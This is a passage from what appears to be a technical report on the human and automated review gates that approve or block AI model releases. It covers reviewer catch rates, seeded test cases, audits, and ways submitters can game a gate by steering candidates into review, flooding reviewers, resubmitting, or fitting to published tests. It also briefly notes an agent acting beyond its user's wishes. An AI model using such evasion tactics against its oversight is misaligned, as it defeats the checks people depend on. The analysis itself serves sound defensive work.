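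The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap, because one condition was a clinic and the other a laboratory. But the gap matters more than its cause to a company that wants to know its catch rate, since a special test session would have given a rate of 88% when the rate in daily work was 70%. In the running example, with 5% of sound candidates wrongly blocked, a catch rate of 88% would justify reviewing bands 2 and 3, but 70% justifies reviewing only band 3.

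*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell a target from a distractor didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect is probably smaller than the reported average, because the smallest studies found the largest shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results went unpublished.

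If the rarity of unsafe candidates mainly shifts reviewers' standards, reviewers can catch more of them by being stricter, but they will also block more sound ones. A 10-point increase in the catch rate is worth up to a 15-point increase in the false-block rate in band 3, but only a 3-point increase in band 2, where nearly every candidate is sound.

The effect is probably smaller for a release team than for a radiologist. About 13% of the candidates in band 3 are unsafe, whereas targets appeared in only 2% to 5% of trials in most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed. Searching an image is also very different from a two-day investigation. A person who checks thousands of individual outputs from a system that is nearly always right is a closer match to those studies.

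Ali and colleagues, who tested their gate at a global bank, suspect that rubber-stamping will become a problem as models improve. They estimate the rate of uncaught errors by multiplying a model's error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss. In their pilot, one model made unsupported claims in 3.2% of credit memo sentences and another in 1.6%. If reviewers caught 70% of the first model's errors but only 40% of the second's, because they had come to trust it, 0.96% of sentences would contain an uncaught error either way, even though the second model makes half as many errors. Ali and colleagues predict that catch rates for fluent, well-cited drafts are below 70% and fall as the drafts improve, but they have not yet measured this.

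### Staff who overruled a wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found much better judgment among staff who decide which calls to investigate at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the US. From August 2016, a model gave staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It marked the riskiest as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault meant that some of the scores staff saw were wrong. The researchers later compared these with the scores the model should have given.

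Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, because more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

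The staff were clearly not rubber-stamping, but the score did influence them. They still investigated most of the calls that the system marked by mistake, and they noticed overstated scores mainly at the top of the scale. Most of the errors were also small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Staff still had information from the call and the county's records, so they could see correct information even when the model's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and new staff who have always worked with the score might do worse.

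Of these settings, the hotline looks most like release review. Staff weighed several kinds of evidence, and they investigated about 45% of calls, so serious cases were not unusual. They also had information that the model lacked. Release reviewers won't have that advantage if they see only the gate's own test results, so the company should give them the full transcripts and let them try the candidate themselves.

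### Why a high approval rate proves little

Reviewers should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is sound, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't checking. If the gate sent only band 2 to review, perfect reviewers would approve 97% of it, which is also the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. A planted command, rather than the approval rate, showed that users weren't reading those prompts carefully. Likewise, frequent dismissals of drug-safety alerts don't prove that doctors are careless, since a dismissal is a mistake only if the alert was relevant to the patient.

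A moderate approval rate doesn't prove that reviews are careful either. The table shows what four kinds of reviewer would do with the 200 past candidates in bands 2 to 4, of which 31 were unsafe.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Unsafe candidates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 31 |
| Misses 30% of unsafe candidates, blocks 5% of sound ones | 84.9% | 22 |
| Blocks 31 candidates at random | 84.5% | 5 |
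| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

The approval rate exposes only the last reviewer. Even there, a company would need to know that the queue contained unsafe candidates.

Comparisons within the record are more informative. If reviewers approve as many candidates in band 4 as in band 2, they probably aren't using the evidence. A catch rate that falls over a long session, as it did in Anthropic's study, suggests fatigue or habit. Whenever the company finds that a bug distorted the gate's scores, it can repeat the hotline analysis on its own records to check whether reviewers followed the incorrect scores.

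### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

Seeded cases, which contain a deliberately planted problem, directly measure whether reviewers catch problems, and airports use them routinely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was artificial, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

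The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues is a good model for a release gate. They gave the inserted images fictitious names and records, kept the results out of the official files, and told a radiologist about an insertion only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The 50 cancer-free images were also essential because they showed how often radiologists raised a false alarm (20% of the time in normal work). A company that seeds only unsafe cases can't estimate f, and it would give a perfect score to a reviewer who blocked everything.

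The company could make a seeded candidate by renaming an old candidate that turned out to be unsafe, or by training a known defect into a sound model. The release system must block it even if every reviewer approves it. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing ran when someone approved the dangerous command.

The biggest problem is the small number of cases. Suppose reviewers stop 14 of 20 unsafe seeded candidates, a catch rate of 70%. The exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. With f at 5%, that range covers three different policies:

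| Catch rate | Release threshold | Block threshold | Bands sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 5.4% | 12% | none |
| 70% | 3.5% | 19% | 3 |
| 88% | 2.8% | 35% | 2 and 3 |

Narrowing the interval to about ±10 points would take roughly 80 seeded cases, or four years at 20 a year. A small test is much better at detecting outright rubber-stamping. If reviewers stopped only 2 of the 20, the upper end of the interval would be 32%, well below the 53% needed to make band 3 worth reviewing.

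Ali and colleagues recommend recording three measures alongside the catch rate. The false acceptance rate is the share of all defective outputs, both seeded and real, that reviewers accept. Review burden is the minutes reviewers spend on each task. The unplanned intervention rate is the share of runs in which a person has to step in outside the planned checkpoints. If the false acceptance rate is much higher than expected from the seeded test, the seeded defects are probably too easy. Ali and colleagues also treat the review process as part of the system under test, so a bank that shortens its reviews has to evaluate the system again.

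### Do seeded cases make reviewers more careful?

Adding 20 unsafe seeded cases to a year's 60 candidates from band 3 would raise the unsafe share of the queue from 13% to 35%. If reviewers miss unsafe cases because they are rare, seeding could improve the catch rate as well as measure it.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, a T appeared in 10% of 250 trials. When they added 50 trials that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each one, the students found more Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

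The benefit didn't carry over to other targets. When people searched for either a T or an O but the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials made people look sooner at shapes resembling the more common target but didn't make them inspect more shapes overall, which may explain this. If release reviewers behave similarly, a company that seeds only candidates with jailbreak problems will get reviewers who are better at finding jailbreaks but no better at noticing sycophancy, and it will have measured the catch rate only for jailbreaks. The company should vary the defects and include kinds that its tests handle badly.

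Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only one helped. Short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback reduced misses but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. The evidence for seeding is therefore stronger as a way to measure how often reviewers miss problems than as a way to help them miss fewer.

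Feedback on ordinary cases can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they learned the result of every trial, presumably because most results confirmed that answer. It would be sensible to tell reviewers promptly when they miss a seeded defect, but not to tell them every time a release goes well.

### Designing the review

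The company should hide the gate's estimate until reviewers have recorded a provisional decision, so that they can't simply follow it. This also gives the company two separate opinions to compare. The case for doing this rests more on logic than on direct tests, though the hotline staff, who had learned to judge calls without a score, are an encouraging example. Even with the estimate hidden, if the gate defers only band 3, reviewers who know the thresholds can work out that the estimated risk is between 3.5% and 19%.

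Making people answerable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which people showed less of this bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. In another simulator study, people did better after the experimenters explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

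Written reasons are one way to create that responsibility in a release review. A useful form would ask which evidence the reviewer examined and what finding would have led to a block. It should ask this for approvals as well as blocks, because otherwise reviewers can finish sooner by approving. A reviewer can get a language model to write a convincing reason in seconds, so someone should occasionally compare the reasons with the logs of what the reviewer opened.

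A second reviewer is worth paying for only if that person catches problems the first one misses. If one reviewer with a 70% catch rate approves a band 3 candidate, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 13% to 4.6%, which is still above the 3.5% release threshold. A second review would save about 40 units a year if it also caught 70% of what the first one missed. If it caught less than 54%, the company would do better to release the candidate after one approval.

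People often make the same mistakes, so a second reviewer may miss what the first one missed. In the flight simulations, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on having two people search for rare targets as inconclusive. In Anthropic's study, human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Auto mode caught 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that people had approved, or 88%.

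An automated check may therefore be a better second reviewer than another person, provided it uses different evidence from the gate. However, the commands in that test were obviously dangerous. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

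None of this helps if reviewers can object but can't stop a release. If a manager overrules an objection to an unsafe candidate, that counts as a miss. If reviewers recognise 90% of unsafe candidates and managers overrule a quarter of those objections, the catch rate is 68%, and the company should use that figure to set its thresholds. A seeded test should run through to the final decision, and managers should know no more about it than reviewers do.

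## When submitters aim for the deferred region

The catch rate also affects which candidates reach reviewers, because teams respond to the gate. If the gate would block a team's candidate, human review gives it another chance of release. Suppose the candidate is unsafe, and the team values a release at 50 units and a block at zero. Reviewers with a 70% catch rate miss the defect 30% of the time, so getting into review is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 units to the team. At a 20% catch rate, it is worth 40.

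The company loses more than the team gains. When an unsafe candidate moves from the block region into review, the company loses 2 units on the review itself. If reviewers catch 70% of unsafe candidates, the risk of a false release adds an expected loss of 30 units, for a total of 32. If they catch only 20%, the total rises to 82. Weak review misses more unsafe candidates and also draws more of them into the queue.

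A team that believes in its model may keep adjusting it until the gate stops blocking it. If the adjustments change the test results but not the defect, the effect is the same as if the team had been dishonest.

Aiming for the deferred region also harms teams with sound candidates. When reviewers catch 70% of unsafe candidates and wrongly block 5% of sound ones, the gate sends band 3 to review and blocks band 4. If five of the 20 unsafe candidates in band 4 move to band 3 without becoming any safer, 13 of the 65 candidates in band 3, or 20%, are unsafe. That is just above the block threshold of 19%, so blocking the whole band, including its 52 sound candidates, would have a lower expected loss than reviewing it.

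### Flooding

A team can also overload reviewers by submitting too much, even if every candidate is sound. When the gate defers bands 3 and 4, reviewers receive 2 candidates a week and can handle 2.5. One extra deferral a week raises the load to 3, so the backlog grows by one candidate every two weeks. A team might cause this by splitting one update into several submissions, or by submitting every variant instead of choosing the best.

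Whether a flood also helps unsafe candidates depends on how the company handles the overflow. If it releases candidates that have waited too long, submitters can use a long queue to avoid review. If reviewers hurry instead and their catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, the value of sending them an unsafe candidate rises from 15 units to 25, which encourages more such submissions.

A surcharge that rises as the queue grows is less risky than it might seem. When reviewers are busy, it makes the gate release band 2 without review, but it never benefits bands 3 and 4, because the gate blocks them once the surcharge is high enough. The company can protect other teams by limiting each team to one candidate in the queue at a time, so a team that submits ten mostly delays itself.

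### When an unsafe submitter gains nothing by applying

Economists have studied the same incentive in drug approval. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a regulator and a company that knows whether its drug works. The regulator commits to a test, and the company then decides whether to pay for a clinical trial. Call the cost of the trial k, the value of approval V, and the chance that a bad drug passes r. The company's expected profit from submitting a bad drug is

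r × V − k

so it gains nothing if r is at most k/V. The regulator can therefore keep bad drugs out without a perfect test, provided that trying is expensive enough.

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates this limit for late-stage trials. The average trial cost $119.2 million and the average approval was worth about $802 million, which gives a limit of 14.9%. The limit falls to 2.7% for the top-selling tenth of drugs, which sold 5.5 times the average, so the test has to be stricter when approval is worth more.

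*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, submitting an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion and the test is equally accurate, submitting one earns $40 million on average. If companies then submit 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective ones pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

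A release gate gives an unsafe candidate two ways through, so

r = chance of automatic release + chance of deferral × (1 − catch rate)

In the running example, 4 of the 32 past unsafe candidates were in bands 1 and 2, which the gate releases, and 8 were in band 3, which it sends to human review. If reviewers catch 70% of the unsafe candidates they see, r is 4/32 + 8/32 × 0.3, or 20%. A team that knows its candidate is unsafe but doesn't know which band it will land in expects a payoff of 10 units from submitting it. If submitting takes 1 unit of work, r must be 2% or less to deter the team. Trials deter makers of bad drugs partly because they cost millions, while an automated test run may cost the submitter almost nothing.

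Deferring more candidates doesn't necessarily help. If the gate sent bands 2 to 4 to the same reviewers, r would rise to 32%, because the reviewers could approve some of the 20 unsafe candidates in band 4 that the gate would otherwise reject.

#### How much deterrence is worth buying

Full deterrence makes most sense when bad proposals are easy to produce. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, argues that anyone could think up thousands of worthless education reforms, so a regulator should worry about an almost unlimited supply of them. A regulator with a definite belief about the mix of proposals should choose a somewhat looser test, which lets in a few slightly bad proposals in return for approving more good ones. As the expected share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the best test approaches the fully deterrent one.

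The company can't learn that share from its records, because they contain only the candidates that teams chose to submit. The 8% unsafe share in the running example reflects submissions under the old gate. If the company adopts a more lenient gate, teams may submit candidates that they previously kept back. The gate itself would then make past and new candidates no longer exchangeable, and the company couldn't foresee the change from its records. Another 32 unsafe candidates, spread across the bands like the existing ones, would add about 656 units of loss, 400 of them from automatic releases.

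The basic theory assumes that submitters know whether their product is good, which AI teams often don't. Tetenov shows that the same limit works for uncertain submitters under some extra assumptions about their payoffs and the test data. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also study submitters who have only private beliefs about their product. They find that a regulator's error rates change in a consistent direction on each side of a critical threshold, and check the model against public data on drug approvals.

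The assumption that the regulator commits to its rule may be harder to satisfy. Code applies the same threshold to everyone, but a reviewer can give in to a team that has already announced a launch date. If teams expect this, the written rule won't deter them.

#### Letting the size of a release depend on the evidence

Bates and colleagues also consider approvals of different sizes. Their regulator caps the profit a company can make, and the cap rises with the evidence. A contract is *incentive-aligned* if the expected cap for any ineffective product is no more than the cost of the trial. Once the cap is divided by that cost, this is the same condition that the bets in an e-process have to meet.

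A regulator who knows nothing about the mix of products provably gets the best worst-case result from incentive-aligned contracts, and only from those. If any bad product is profitable to submit, enough bad products could arrive to leave the regulator worse off than if it had approved nothing.

A company could use this idea to release a candidate in stages. Suppose a team pays 1 unit to submit and values a full release at 50. In the earlier betting game, the candidate with 2 failures in 200 tests finished with 6.3 units, enough for a release worth about an eighth of the full value. The candidate with 4 failures in 400 tests finished with 40, enough for four fifths. A full release would require 50. Staging the release this way removes the expected profit from submitting an unsafe candidate, but the first users still face its defects, so it suits defects that cause limited harm and that the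 company can reverse.

Bates and colleagues extend their contracts to several rounds of testing, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies applicants who adapt their experiments as they go. Such applicants are closer to AI teams, which revise a candidate after each test.

### When a deferral is worth something to the submitter

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) finds that deferral can deter manipulation, but the result depends on what a deferred submitter receives. In the paper's main example, submitters have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero are qualified. A submitter can't change its true score but can change the score the classifier receives, at a cost that rises with the square of the change.

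Suppose submitters will change their scores by at most 1 point to win approval. If the classifier approves everyone at zero or above, unqualified submitters between −1 and 0 raise their scores and are approved. If it defers everyone between −1 and 1, an unqualified submitter would need to move more than 1 point to win approval, so none of them tries. When a deferral counts a fifth as much as an error, the decision maker's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

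The proof that the best deferral rule never increases the loss is simple, because the decision maker can always choose never to defer. Deferral is less certain to deter manipulation. If manipulation is so easy that every unqualified submitter can reach the approval threshold, the deferral band can make them manipulate up to three times as much on average without preventing any errors.

Alkarmi and colleagues assume that deferred submitters get nothing, but a release gate gives them a chance of approval, which changes the result. If deferral leads to approval 30% of the time, it is worth a change of up to √0.3, or 0.55 points. Unqualified submitters between −1.55 and −1 would then move into the deferral band instead of staying where they were. At an 80% chance of approval, the range begins at −1.89 and includes nearly everyone the classifier would otherwise reject.

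This also affects how wide the band should be. Alkarmi and colleagues find that a decision maker who expects manipulation tends to defer more. Deferring more may be sensible if reviewers are strict, but if they miss many unsafe candidates, a wider band gives submitters an easier target.

### Adversarial robustness with a reject option

Research on adversarial robustness studies inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In several papers, the classifier can reject such inputs, and most of these papers count every rejection of an altered input as a success.

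*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) counts abstention as an error on normal inputs but not on altered ones. A classifier that always abstains therefore has no adversarial error, though it is useless on normal inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi compare a simple rule, which abstains near the boundary between classes, with CARL, a method that learns the classifier and the abstention region together. CARL had lower error on both normal and altered images in two standard datasets.

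In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that enlarging the abstention region always reduces adversarial error and always increases error on normal inputs. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because each extra abstention removes a possible adversarial error and adds a possible normal one. They argue that abstaining avoids the wrong answer an attacker wants. That is reasonable for a self-driving car that can hand control to an alert driver, but the submitter of an unsafe model may want the release gate to defer to a human.

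A gate's error rate should therefore include the mistakes reviewers make on rejected inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of altered inputs wrong and rejects another 60%. The usual measure gives an error rate of 10%. If reviewers get 30% of the rejected inputs wrong, the error rate for the whole process is 28%, and if they get 80% wrong, it is 58%. These figures leave out the cost of the reviews.

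Some researchers do penalize rejections. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier and a rejection rule against the worst small change to each input, with a fixed penalty for rejecting it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen without such a penalty. An earlier method, CCAT, rejected only 1.8% of normal images of handwritten digits and had an accuracy of 75.5% under attack when rejections counted as successes. But 99.3% of the images could be altered so that CCAT rejected them, with changes no larger than a twentieth of the maximum allowed in the test. If every rejection went to a person, tiny changes to the inputs could create more cases than reviewers could handle.

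Chen and colleagues set a high penalty for rejecting a slightly altered input and lower the penalty as the alteration grows. Their method, CPR, reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% on a standard set of small photographs, including under kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. These penalties don't fit a release gate well, because a reviewer needs as much time for a heavily altered candidate as for a slightly altered one and may be just as likely to miss its defect.

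#### Attacks on the choice of reviewer

In learning to defer, a trained router sends each case either to a model or to one of several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, consider attackers who make the router send cases to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker has chosen. The attacker might choose an expert who is weak, or a business partner who earns a fee for each case. The paper therefore doesn't assume that deferring a case makes it safe.

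Their defence, SARD, penalises the router during training for how much its scores can change when the input changes slightly. They tested it against existing routers on three tasks, with trained models or simulated experts in place of people.

| Task and measure | Router | No attack | General misrouting | Worst result when steered to one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 categories, accuracy | existing | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
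| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, typical error (lower is better) | existing | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs, precision score | existing | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

(The table takes the precision scores in the last column from attacks that steered cases to the animal expert for both routers. SARD's score for the vehicle expert was 39.5.)

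Without an attack, SARD reduced accuracy on the image task by 5.8 points and barely affected performance on the other two tasks. Misrouting attacks still reduced its accuracy on the image task by another 17 points. Montreuil and colleagues also warn that attackers could overload experts, but these results measure only the quality of the answers, so they don't show whether SARD keeps a queue short.

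*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to systems that learn to predict and to defer at the same time. An attack on such a system can change both the prediction and the decision to defer. In a release gate, the test score likewise determines both how risky a candidate looks and whether a person reviews it.

When a company has several reviewers, their average catch rate can be misleading. If one reviewer catches 90% of unsafe candidates and another catches 50%, the average is 70%, but a team that can get the weaker reviewer expects 25 units instead of the 15 implied by the average. The company should therefore assign candidates at random among the reviewers qualified to judge them, rather than let teams choose.

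### Charging for deferrals

Charging teams for each deferral can remove their incentive to submit unsafe candidates. By the condition above, a flat fee must be at least the value of a missed defect to the team, which is 15 units at a 70% catch rate. Teams with sound candidates, who are the large majority in band 3, would also pay the fee.

A fairer option is a deposit that the team loses only if reviewers block the candidate. For an unsafe candidate with release value V, the expected gain is (1 − catch rate) × V and the expected loss is catch rate × deposit. For the loss to at least match the gain, the deposit must be at least V × (1 − catch rate)/catch rate. The table uses a V of 50 units and assumes that reviewers wrongly block 5% of sound candidates.

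| Catch rate | Flat fee needed | Deposit needed | Expected loss of deposit for a sound candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 15 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 200 | 10 |

When review is good, the deposit costs honest teams little. When review is poor, the deposit has to be so large that people would probably refuse it. The company would then do better to improve the reviews or block more candidates automatically. The required deposit also rises with the value of the release, so one that works for minor updates won't deter a team with a flagship product.

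A company could apply the charge by deducting reviewer hours from the team's budget or moving its next candidate down the queue. It should never charge a team for a defect that the team itself reports, because that would give the team a reason to keep quiet.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different costs, so that an applicant's choice reveals something about its private beliefs. A company could try this by offering teams different combinations of deposit and testing, but it would need to know roughly how much teams value a release.

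Preventing congestion requires a much smaller charge. At 2 deferrals a week, it is about 2.8 units, made up of 2 for the review and 0.8 for the delay to other candidates. This charge would make a team think before submitting ten variants, but it wouldn't deter a team that expects to gain 15 units from an unsafe candidate.

### Limits and records of resubmission

Repeated submissions can undo the effect of a good catch rate. If three reviews are independent and each catches 70% of unsafe candidates, an unsafe candidate has a 66% chance of getting through at least one, which is worth 33 units to the team. Even with a limit of two submissions, the chance is 51%.

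Tetenov points out that repeated attempts don't help bad applicants if every attempt costs the full amount and one attempt is unprofitable. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, similarly conclude that studies testing several hypotheses need stricter standards when the extra tests cost the researcher nothing, but not when costs rise in proportion to the number of tests. A correction for repeated attempts therefore matters most when a company lets teams resubmit for free.

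Unrestricted appeals can do more harm than good. Suppose that whenever reviewers block a candidate in band 3, its team can ask for a fresh review of the same candidate. Across 400 candidates, appeals would release about 2.5 more sound candidates, avoiding 25 units of loss, but also about 1.7 more unsafe ones, adding 168 units. Appeals should therefore require new evidence or a relevant change to the candidate.

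The record of earlier attempts matters more than the exact limit. Reviewers should see the previous objections and check whether the team has fixed the cause. If the candidate hasn't materially changed, the gate should combine old and new test results, as it would for repeated runs. The company should link records by the model's origin as well as by its name and team, since a renamed candidate may contain the same defect. Honest teams also resubmit often, so a long history is a reason to look at what changed, not proof that anyone is gaming the gate.

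### Block rules, random audits and hidden tests

A rule that blocks candidates with specific defects, whatever their scores, denies them a second chance in review. AGO's critical checks are such rules. If an average score decided instead, good answers elsewhere could compensate for a leak of personal data. The rule has to bind reviewers too, because if they can waive it, a failed check only sends the candidate back to review.

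Such rules can be worthwhile even if imperfect. Suppose a new check catches half of the unsafe candidates in every band and wrongly blocks 2% of the sound ones. If reviewers still catch 70% of the remaining unsafe candidates, the check saves the company about 260 units over 400 candidates, not counting the cost of running it. It also halves the value of aiming for review, from 15 units to 7.5. The check stops being worthwhile if it wrongly blocks more than about 10% of sound candidates. A check for defects that people find hard to define, such as sycophancy, may not be that reliable.

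Random audits prevent teams from treating any region as free of review, but they are a weak deterrent. Suppose reviewers examine a random 10% of the candidates in bands 1 and 2 before release. With a 70% catch rate, an unsafe candidate in those bands still has a 93% chance of release, worth 46.5 units. To remove the incentive through punishment alone, the company would need a penalty of about 664 units for teams whose candidates fail. The audits would take 30 reviews a year and prevent only about one false release every four years. They are worth doing mainly because the company learns what its gate is releasing. Auditing blocked candidates as well can reveal sound ones, but the company shouldn't release a blocked candidate merely because reviewers found no defect. Reviewers can miss defects, so that policy would give teams a chance of getting unsafe candidates released even after the gate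 blocked them.

Hidden tests make it harder for a team to improve its score without improving the candidate. In Alkarmi and colleagues' example, halving the distance that submitters can profitably move also halves the decision maker's loss, as long as deferral and manipulation are within the range where deferral deters every unqualified submitter. A candidate that does much better on published tests than on hidden ones of the same kind and difficulty may have been fitted to the published ones, so the gate can treat that gap as evidence of risk.

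The company should still publish the release standard, the block rules and the consequences of failure, because a rule can't deter people who don't know about it. But it can keep the test questions hidden. Each resubmission reveals a little about them, so the company has to replace some regularly. New questions have no record of past outcomes, so the company can run them alongside the old ones for a while to check whether the estimated risks still hold. Teams also need enough feedback to fix real defects. The company can provide this by describing the kind of failure and giving examples from outside the hidden set.

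## Auditing the gate and resetting its thresholds

A company has to reset its thresholds from time to time because teams adapt to the gate, reviewers join and leave, and new kinds of models appear. It needs data on new outcomes to do this, but the old thresholds determine which outcomes it sees.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Nobody finds out whether a candidate the gate blocked would have done harm, and the harm from an unsafe release may take months to appear. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it. Medicine has an older version called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,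 notes that the records available for judging a new system come from the process it is meant to improve.

Suppose reviewers at the company in the running example catch 70% of unsafe candidates and wrongly block 5% of sound ones. The company therefore releases bands 1 and 2, reviews band 3 and blocks band 4. If the next 400 candidates resemble the last 400, the new record will be wrong for every band except the first.

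Band 4 will have no outcomes, so the unsafe share among candidates with known outcomes will be at most 12 in 360, or 3.3%, compared with 8% among all candidates. If the true risk in band 4 fell from 50% to 10%, reviewing the band would cost less than blocking it, but the company would go on blocking 36 sound candidates in every 40 without noticing. In band 3, the company may record reviewers' decisions as if they were outcomes, even though nearly a third of the roughly eight candidates they block will be sound. In band 2, if only one of the three unsafe releases has caused a visible incident by the reset, the measured risk will be 1% instead of 3%.

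Retraining a risk score on such a record can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose applicants would all repay, but whose model accepts only the 10% with a certain feature. After retraining on those loans, the model is as confident as its settings allow that the feature matters. If it had been retrained on outcomes for all applicants, it would have accepted everyone. The paper's method uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and assumes the worst outcomes within a plausible range for the rest. In lending experiments, it performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, someone has to choose the plausible range, and a company that has never examined its blocked candidates has little basis for choosing one.

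### Auditing a random sample

The company can get some of the missing outcomes by sending a random sample of automatic decisions to reviewers:

1. Fix the chance of an audit for each band in advance, with a higher chance near the thresholds, where a small change in risk could change the decision.
2. Draw the cases with a random number generator.
3. Mix them into the normal review queue without revealing what the gate decided.
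4. Weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection, so that a case with a 10% chance counts as ten.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits over a panel of AI judges when there is a budget for them, because the audits' validity depends on a design that the evaluator controls. The weighted estimate from the audits is right on average even if the company also uses an inaccurate model to predict the unaudited results.

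Suppose the company audits 15 of its 300 automatic releases, 5 from the 200 in band 1 and 10 from the 100 in band 2. Each band 1 audit counts as 40 releases and each band 2 audit as 10. If the auditors find one unsafe candidate, and it is in band 2, the weighted estimate is 10 unsafe releases in 300, or 3.3%. Without the weights it would be 1 in 15, or 6.7%. If the unsafe candidate is in band 1 instead, the weighted estimate is 13%. The true figure is 1.3%, so a single year's audit gives a very rough estimate.

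Most years, the audit will find no unsafe releases. If the company audits 5% of releases at random, the 15 cases have an 18.6% chance of including any of the four unsafe releases. Drawing more from band 2, as above, raises this to 29%. If auditors miss 30% of the defects in the cases they review, the random audit's chance of detecting an unsafe release is about 13%. For an 80% chance of including at least one unsafe release, the company would have to audit 99 of the 300. Together with the 60 reviews of band 3, that is more than the 125 reviews its team can do in 50 weeks.

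A clean audit is weak evidence too. Fifteen audits without a defect rule out only a risk above 18%, at 95% confidence, and only if the releases were selected at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the audited cases establish on their own from what random sampling adds. On their own, 15 clean audits show nothing about the other 285 releases, so up to 95% of all releases could be unsafe.

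Audits of band 4 are much more informative, because a change there would be large. Suppose the company re-reviews ten blocked candidates and the auditors are accurate. If the risk is still 50%, they have a 1% chance of finding at most one unsafe candidate. If the risk has fallen to 5%, the chance is 91%. The company can find out for 20 units a year whether it has started to block far too many candidates.

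### Audits also use reviewers' time

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this trade-off for payment fraud, where banks also approve, review or block. The framework lets the bank automate decisions for a range of scores only if random audits support it, and sends everything else to analysts. Deng tested it by simulating audits on past e-commerce payments, with outcomes arriving three days late.

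| Share of payments audited | Share needing human review, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With few audits, the bank lacked the evidence to automate more payments. With many, the audits used up the time that automation saved.

Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee a limit on the present risk without an assumption about how fast that risk can change. The framework subtracts an allowance for change from the limit. To be 95% confident that its risk is at most 2%, the company needs 149 clean audits with no allowance, 199 with an allowance of half a percentage point and 299 with an allowance of one point. With an allowance of two points, no number of audits is enough. At 15 audits a year, even 149 would take about ten years, so a release gate this small can use audits to detect a large failure but not to prove a strict limit.

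### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

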